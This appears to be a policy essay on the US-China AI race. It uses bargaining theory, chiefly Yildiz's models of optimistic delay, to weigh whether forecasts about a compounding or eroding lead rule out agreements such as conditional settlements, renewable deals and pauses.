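At a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, the moderator of a discussion among prominent Chinese AI researchers asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered 20 per cent and called even that "very optimistic", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Geopolitechs' transcript, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), also gives 20 per cent, but press reports such as The Decoder's *Chinese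 AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* put his estimate below that.

Lin's main reason was compute. He thought American developers might have 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese ones. He said they put a huge amount of it into research on next-generation models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve existing customers.

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (Z.AI), warned his colleagues not to take too much comfort from the success of Chinese open models, because most American models are closed. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said the gap "might still be widening", but in Geopolitechs's version, he said it may not have narrowed. The second claim is much weaker, because it would also be true if the gap had stayed the same.

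Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful. He thought the chance of a Chinese company leading was "quite high", because Chinese companies quickly reproduce whatever others have shown to work and often improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles. But he thought they would need advanced chipmaking machines, business customers willing to pay, and more people prepared to bet on unproven ideas. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to introduce the next major approach to AI by 2027, he chose OpenAI.

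The panel also discussed systems that learn and improve by themselves. Yao said this was already happening, since Claude wrote 95 per cent of the code for its own project, but he described the change as gradual. Lin thought automating AI research might not require much self-learning, because training models could become a standardised process. Neither argued that automation would let the United States pull away.

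Lin was pessimistic because he expected the United States to stay ahead, given its chips and long head start. This is not quite the same as believing that a lead compounds, since the American lead could hold steady or even shrink. His 20 per cent was an estimate of the chance that a Chinese company would be in front, and a follower can close most of a gap without overtaking.

These developers had reasons to sound both gloomy and confident. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) quoted an analyst who suggested that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips. But Zhipu had just gone public in Hong Kong, so Tang had a financial reason to be upbeat, and Lin remarked that speakers at such events were not supposed to discourage everyone. Their doubts are more credible because they were awkward to express, but the speakers voiced them six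 months before Kimi K3 and may have changed their minds since.

### What Chinese officials and state media say

Chinese state media present a much smaller gap. In October, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, as saying that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. It also quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the government's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, who considered Chinese models broadly comparable with the best foreign ones in basic capabilities.

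Zhang's estimate is shorter than the smallest lag Epoch AI recorded from 2023 to 2025. It may be right briefly on a particular test, but the independent series give little support for it as a general estimate. The Chinese government benefits if people think the gap is small, because that makes Chinese models more attractive to foreign customers and suggests that American export controls have failed. China Daily's choice of experts is therefore better evidence of the impression Beijing wants to give than of its actual view.

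Senior Chinese officials have said less about the trend. According to ABC News, top leaders want China to speed up AI development and become technologically self-reliant while controlling the risks. That policy makes sense whether they expect to catch up or fear falling further behind.

In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that hostile forces could use AI against the country's political system. He named Claude and GPT as examples of models that could make it easier to find and exploit software flaws. His article suggests that at least one senior official takes American cyber capabilities seriously, though a security ministry gains influence when others see a threat. It doesn't show whether he expects the American lead to grow. None of these statements deals with self-improvement, so we can't tell from them whether China's leaders accept the main argument for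 a compounding lead.

### What American officials say

American officials often describe the lead as short or under threat, but they draw different conclusions. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States should not slow development with excessive regulation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an American model.

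In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that American companies were adopting Chinese models because of their low cost and "near-frontier performance." But it also found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

The lead looks fragile if Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. But if they are good mainly because their developers copy American models, the lead should grow once the United States prevents the copying. Treasury Secretary Bessent seemed to hold the second view in September, when he said that distillation would never put China ahead.

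Each claim serves a domestic political purpose. Sacks's warning was an argument against regulation. The committee used its findings to recommend American open-weight alternatives and penalties for illicit extraction. Bessent's confidence reflects well on the administration. Test results can also be politically useful, and The Decoder suggested that CAISI, as part of the government, probably had its own agenda. CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance, which offers some protection against bias.

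### Whether these beliefs rule out a deal

In the example with 100 units to divide, no deal is possible if the leader is sure its lead will compound and the follower is sure it will erode. Public statements seem to point to the opposite beliefs. Many American officials call the lead fragile, and some leading Chinese developers doubt they will overtake their American rivals. If the two governments held those views, the bargaining range would be wide.

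Bargaining theory predicts that each side will exaggerate its own prospects. China Daily's articles fit this prediction, but the American warnings and the Chinese developers' doubts don't, probably because the speakers were mostly addressing their own governments, voters and investors.

American warnings are also usually conditional. An official who says the lead will disappear unless Washington tightens its controls may expect Washington to tighten them, and a Chinese official who accepts everything Lin said about compute may expect domestic chips to end the shortage. Each would then have a reason to wait, so they would not reach a deal even though both publicly worry about falling behind.

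The outcome depends heavily on whose view Beijing shares. Suppose Chinese leaders used Lin's 20 per cent as the chance that the lead erodes and the other 80 per cent as the chance that it compounds. They would expect the leader to get 82 units later and concede up to 87 now. Even an American government certain of compounding would accept 85, so a deal would be possible whatever Washington believed.

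That treats every failure to overtake as a compounding lead, which is probably too pessimistic for China. If Chinese leaders instead split the 80 per cent evenly between a compounding lead and a stable one, they would expect the leader to get 70 and would concede up to 75. An American government that put the chance of compounding at 70 per cent and erosion at 30 per cent would accept 73, so a deal would still be possible, but a government certain of compounding would refuse. If Chinese leaders thought more like Zhang and gave erosion an 80 per cent chance and compounding 20 per cent, they would concede no more than 63, and neither American government would accept.

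Outsiders know very little about what either leadership privately expects, and they have even less evidence about China's than about America's. The House report has a classified annex, so Congress may have evidence the public has not seen.

Each government's actions give some clues about how it reads the gap. In January, Semafor reported that Beijing was poised to approve imports of H200 chips despite its policy of self-sufficiency, which suggests that Chinese leaders took the shortage of compute seriously. Washington's chip controls suggest that American leaders think the lead needs protecting and that they can protect it. Both policies are compatible with the pair of beliefs that blocks a deal. But the two governments would also act this way if neither knew whether the lead would grow or shrink and each wanted to avoid falling behind.

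## Agreements between states that forecast differently

If the American and Chinese governments told each other everything they knew about their AI systems, they might still disagree about whether the lead would compound or erode, because the same facts about chips, secrecy and automated research can support more than one forecast. In the example with 100 units to divide, this disagreement alone rules out a deal if the leader is confident that the lead will compound and the follower is confident that it will erode. Economists have studied the same problem in lawsuits and wage disputes, where both sides often expect to win, and their work suggests that such confidence prevents a deal only under certain conditions.

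### When optimism delays a deal

Economic models usually assume a *common prior*, which means that people with the same information hold the same beliefs. *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) drops this assumption. In its model, two players divide a dollar that loses value each time they fail to agree. In each round, one player, chosen at random, makes an offer, and the other accepts or refuses it. Making the offer is an advantage because the other player will accept anything worth at least as much as waiting. Both players may overestimate how often they will make the offer.

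Suppose there are only two rounds. The dollar shrinks to 60 cents in the second round and is worth nothing afterwards, and each player is certain that they will make the second offer. Whoever makes it will take all 60 cents, since the other has nothing left to wait for. Each player therefore demands at least 60 cents in the first round. Together they demand at least $1.20 for a single dollar, so they cannot agree.

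With four rounds, the same confidence does not delay agreement. The dollar is now worth 100, 60, 36 and 21.6 cents in successive rounds, and each player is certain of making every later offer. In the last round, whoever makes the offer takes all 21.6 cents. Each player expects to make that offer, so in the third round both demand 21.6 of the 36 cents available and there is no deal. In the second, 60 cents covers both demands, so the player who makes the offer gives the other 21.6 cents and keeps 38.4. In the first round, each player therefore expects 38.4 cents from waiting, and they settle at once because a dollar covers both demands.

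Yildiz proves that two players will agree immediately if both know they will stay optimistic for long enough without changing their minds. Each player's stubbornness limits what the other can gain by waiting. If each round of delay destroys a tenth of the value, disagreement can last at most six rounds, however optimistic the players are.

The 100-unit example resembles the two-round game because it treats the later division as final. If talks continued after the size of the lead had changed, a leader that hoped for 90 units later would face a follower that still expected its position to improve and still refused to concede that much. That should lower the leader's hopes and make an early deal easier.

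But the theorem covers only optimism about shares in a future agreement, which the other side has to accept. In another of Yildiz's examples, each player is sure it will soon be able to take well over half the dollar without the other's consent, and the two don't settle, however many rounds remain.

A decisive strategic advantage would be an option of this kind, because a leader that expects to be able to impose its terms doesn't need the follower's agreement. A leader that expects only a stronger negotiating position still needs it. The dominance doctrine is therefore a greater obstacle to an agreement than a belief that the lead will grow but the follower will still be able to refuse the leader's terms.

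### Waiting for events to persuade the other side

People do change their minds, and *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) shows that this can bring the delay back. The players in this version do not know how often each will make offers, but they learn by watching who gets picked to make them. A player who believes its position is strong also expects events to show this soon. If the other player is open to evidence, it seems worth waiting for that player to change its mind and accept worse terms. The other player is waiting for the same reason. Both know that some immediate deal would be better for each of them than the delay, but they cannot agree on which deal.

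The states settle once new evidence changes their minds too slowly to justify waiting, and they can work out that date in advance. Let *y* be the initial disagreement, *p* the number of years it takes to halve, and *r* the share of the value that a year of delay destroys. Yildiz shows that the wait is at most √(*py*/*r*) − *p* years and, unless delay destroys value very quickly, at least √(*py*/(3*r*)) − *p* years.

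The table shows this for two players who each think they have a 70 per cent chance of being the one to make each later offer. Each gives the other only a 30 per cent chance, so their estimates of either player's chance differ by 40 percentage points. A year's delay reduces the value of an agreement by 5 per cent.

| Time for the disagreement to halve | Wait before they settle | Disagreement left when they settle |
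|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 to 9 months | 4 to 7 points |
| 1 year | 8 to 22 months | 14 to 24 points |
| 3 years | 0 to 23 months | 24 to 40 points |
| 8 years or more | None | 40 points |

Two dogmatic players settle immediately because neither has any hope of persuading the other. Open-minded players wait, but they settle well before their forecasts agree. A mediator who tried to reconcile their forecasts before discussing terms could therefore waste a lot of time.

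New AI models appear every few months, so each government can expect plenty of evidence soon about whose forecast is right. Both may be waiting for evidence about chips. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese leaders expect their chip industry to catch up much sooner, each government has a reason to wait, because it expects the next few years of chip production to confirm its own forecast.

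The model's players still need each other's consent after they learn who was right, so it leaves out a danger that matters for AI. The follower might not be convinced that the lead compounds until the leader has a decisive advantage and no longer needs an agreement.

It is also unclear how much delay in real negotiations comes from optimism. Yildiz notes that many researchers blame optimism, but that a study of labour disputes found it could not explain how often the parties settled before arbitration. Ali (2006) points out that Yildiz's theorem about immediate agreement applies to two parties. With more parties, even lasting optimism can cause some delay, which would matter if allies or AI companies also had to consent.

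### What disclosure can fix

The more common explanation for delay is private information, such as a system that only the leader knows about. The leader can remove this obstacle by letting inspectors test the system, and the follower can then offer more.

Disclosure helps much less if the two sides forecast differently from the same facts. Both governments might accept Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26 per cent of its research in August. One might see this as the start of rapid self-improvement, while the other might expect a shortage of chips for experiments to hold progress back. Even if they opened all their laboratories to each other, they could still disagree about what happens next.

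A state's forecast can also be private information. In Yildiz's models, players do better if the other side believes they are very optimistic, so a forecast that a state announces is weak evidence of what it actually expects.

Misjudging the other side's forecast can prevent a deal that both would accept. Suppose the leader thinks compounding and erosion are equally likely. It expects 70 units later, so it will accept 65 now. The follower may hold the same view and concede up to 75, or it may privately be sure of compounding and concede up to 95. If the leader thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the follower is sure of compounding, it does better on average by demanding 95 and risking a refusal than by settling for 75. A follower that shared the leader's view would refuse, even though both sides would have accepted any figure between 65 and 75.

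American officials could make this mistake if they took the gloomy remarks of Chinese developers as a guide to what Chinese leaders think.

### How far ahead is far enough

The debate in the United States has been more about when to seek an agreement than about its terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead. If they slow by more, he expects Chinese projects that have not slowed to pull ahead. In a passage that Qian quotes, he therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

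The limit does not require Washington to believe that its lead will compound. Washington only needs to know how long the lead is and be confident that it will last through the slowdown. A leader that expects its lead to erode should slow down early, while the lead is still long enough to allow it.

Building a larger lead first makes sense only if the lead can grow in months. If the capability gap widens but the follower stays the same number of months behind, the leader gains no extra time. Even if the lead does grow in months, the leader has to keep developing AI at full speed to gain the extra time. For example, a leader that starts seven months ahead and gains three months a year will be 13 months ahead after two years at full speed, which gives it six more months in which to be careful.

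Those six months could still be valuable if they came when AI was most dangerous. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger in an 18-month transition comes in the last three months, so delay is much more valuable late than early. But he also finds that some domestic limits make the leader's development safer while raising the risk to the world, because a rival that keeps racing can catch up just when the systems are most dangerous.

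Anthropic's view that talks are most promising when the United States has a large advantage depends on what Beijing expects. In the example, a follower that is sure the lead will erode concedes no more than 55 units, however far behind it is today. A growing lead might change Beijing's mind, and then Washington would have been right to wait. Yildiz's players reason the same way, though, and Beijing could equally decide that talks would go better once Chinese chips had improved.

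Anthropic also wants a large lead for a reason unrelated to bargaining. It thinks a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the lead has to be.

Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted stricter export controls so that the United States could slow down more comfortably. Nobody had a clear answer, but she inferred from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI, because the anxiety behind it doesn't depend on test results.

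She also argues that several supposed Chinese advantages would make little difference during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. She sees little advantage in Chinese data either, because developers in both countries train on largely the same internet and only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese.

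Qian's argument depends on the lead lasting through the slowdown, which requires the chip shortage to last that long too. That seems fairly safe to assume for a slowdown of a few months, but much less so for one of several years.

A government could roughly calculate how large a lead it needs. If it wants to give up six months of progress and still be three months ahead, it needs a nine-month lead, assuming the follower gains a month for every month of delay. It would need a smaller lead against a follower that relied heavily on copying, since copying gets harder as the gap closes. Publicly committing to a specific lead would also make it harder for the government to keep asking for a larger one.

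### What a worried follower might do

A follower that expects the lead to compound has the most to lose if the United States decides to get ahead first. Its simplest response is to make concessions early. In the example, it can give up 85 to 95 units now and do no worse than if it waited. But concessions that weaken it further, such as giving up its own chip programme, would leave it with little protection if the leader later demanded more.

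The follower could also try to stop the leader. Suppose it can sabotage the leader's data centres, but will lose 20 units to retaliation whether or not the attack works. Success preserves today's balance, which gives the follower 40 units, and failure leaves it with 10, so after retaliation it has either 20 or −10. If the leader demands 85 units, the follower would keep 15 by accepting, and sabotage is better only if its chance of success is above 83 per cent. If the leader demands 95, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. A leader that expects its lead to compound therefore has reason to leave the follower more than the bare minimum.

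With nuclear powers, the losses could be far greater than 20 units, which should make both states more cautious but could also make them more nervous. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could make a disarming first strike possible by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. They note that Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. But a government that feared losing its deterrent might act hastily in a crisis even if its fear was unfounded.

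The weaker side might also automate its nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think it might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A government could do this without attacking anyone, but it would increase the risk of an accidental war.

### A settlement that depends on the outcome

Two governments that cannot agree on a forecast could sign an agreement whose terms depend on the outcome. In the earlier case, the leader gives compounding a 70 per cent chance and the follower gives it 30 per cent. They could sign now and measure the lead on a fixed date by an agreed method. The leader would get 90 units if the gap had widened and 50 if it had narrowed.

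The leader values this agreement at 78 units, above its minimum of 73, and the follower expects to concede 62, below its maximum of 67. Both do better than their limits because they avoid the losses from waiting. They therefore prefer to sign, even though no fixed division would satisfy both.

Other terms would also work.

| Leader's share if the gap widens or narrows | Value to the leader (needs at least 73) | Expected cost to the follower (accepts at most 67) |
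|---|---|---|
| 80 or 60 | 74 | 66 |
| 90 or 50 | 78 | 62 |
| 100 or 40 | 82 | 58 |

The agreement is partly a bet, and both sides prefer larger stakes because each expects to win. But the stakes don't have to be large, since terms as close as 77.5 and 62.5 units would be just enough for both sides to agree. Terms of 90 and 50 units would still satisfy both even if the leader were certain that its lead would compound and the follower were certain that it would erode.

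The first weakness is that the two sides would have to agree on whether to measure the lead in capability or in months. In Gan's simulated race, the gap grows in capability while it shrinks in months, so both sides could claim to have won. A follower could also train its models for the chosen tests or time a release for the week before the measurement, and the leader could rush out a model it would otherwise have tested for longer.

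Keeping the tests secret and averaging results over a full year would make such tricks harder, and a sliding scale would reduce the gain from them. If the leader's share rose steadily from 50 units at a four-month lag to 90 at a 12-month lag, shifting the measured lag by a month would change the share by 5 units. With a single cut-off, the same shift could change it by 40.

If both governments paused AI development, the gap between them would stop changing, and no measure of it could show which forecast was right. To avoid all the losses from waiting to find out, they would have to give up the wasteful and dangerous parts of the race, such as skipping safety tests, while both kept building better systems.

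The second weakness is that the loser may refuse to honor the agreement after power has shifted. Terms of 90 or 50 are fairly safe, because each side gets about what its strength would get it anyway. The gentler terms of 80 or 60 are less safe, because whichever side has gained power will want to reopen the agreement. If the gap widens, the leader is due 80 but is strong enough to take 90. If it narrows, the follower owes the leader 60, though the balance of power would give the leader only 50.

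Even conditional terms of 90 or 50 units could fail if the lead grew much more than expected. A leader that could dominate its rival would not need to leave it the last 10 units, and no court could force it to. The two sides could hand over some benefits at the start, or have a third country hold money or chips, but a leader with a decisive advantage could probably take those too. Conditional terms are therefore most useful if both governments expect the lead to shift the balance of power, but not enough for the leader to dominate its rival.

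### Renewable agreements and Plan A

A simpler option is a short agreement, which settles this year's terms and leaves later years open, so the states don't have to agree on a forecast. A leader that would insist on 85 units in a permanent settlement might accept 60 for one year, because it could ask for more at renewal. A follower that expected the lead to erode could accept the same terms because it would expect to negotiate better ones later.

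A renewable agreement works only if it doesn't change how the lead grows or shrinks. Rules on testing, reporting accidents or keeping people in charge of weapons seem to meet that condition. A pause doesn't, because a leader that expected its lead to compound would lose the growth it was counting on, and a follower that kept buying chips would be able to catch up faster each time the agreement came up for renewal.

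Review dates let governments adjust the terms as they learn, but a date on which the whole agreement expires could make disagreement more likely. In Yildiz's model, disagreement is most likely near the end of the talks, when one last event can decide the outcome and each side expects to benefit from it. An agreement that continued until one government withdrew would avoid a final date, though each government would still have to be ready for the other to leave.

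The AI Futures Project's Plan A is much more ambitious. It includes an agreement in 2029 and a pause from 2035 to 2040. According to Gan, it would also require both countries to make their research transparent during the pause. This would help the follower catch up, so a leader that expected its lead to compound would give up most of what it hoped to gain. Such a leader would have reason to accept only if it thought the race was very dangerous.

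Both governments would have six years before the pause to learn which forecast was better and to build up the inspections. But power could also shift in that time, and a leader that was far ahead by 2035 might no longer want to stop. Conditional terms face the same problem, because a state may refuse to do what it promised when the time comes.

In Gan's main example, growing compute limits cooperation to less than two years, which suggests that a five-year pause would also be hard to enforce. Plan A would therefore probably need to cap new chips as well as count existing ones. A series of shorter pauses with reviews would reveal problems sooner, but it would give both countries more chances to leave.

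### What the dialogue has produced

The agreements Washington and Beijing have reached so far are much closer to the renewable kind. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and a few days later the governments announced their dialogue and incident channel. In November, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

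The main addition by late November was the spoken understanding on human control of military AI, which Trump and Xi reached in an hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have not yet decided which military operations it covers or how much human involvement is enough.

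Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate safety regulations (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). VOA reported that at the same summit he rejected any global rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Neither the incident channel nor the military understanding requires the governments to agree about the lead. A warning about an AI system that has escaped control is useful whoever is ahead. The military understanding may be harder to keep. A country that thought it was falling behind would be more tempted to let machines make decisions quickly, and without monitoring, the other country might not find out.

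Neither measure limits competition over AI capabilities. The Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips and foreign data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed chips among the main remaining disputes. Bessent said after the meeting that the United States had to stay ahead, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

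Trump went further and said that "whoever wins SI wins". If he meant it literally, he expects the winner to be able to take its gains without the loser's consent. Yildiz's theorem gives the least reason to expect an early settlement when a state holds that belief. He and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January were also awaiting a decision.
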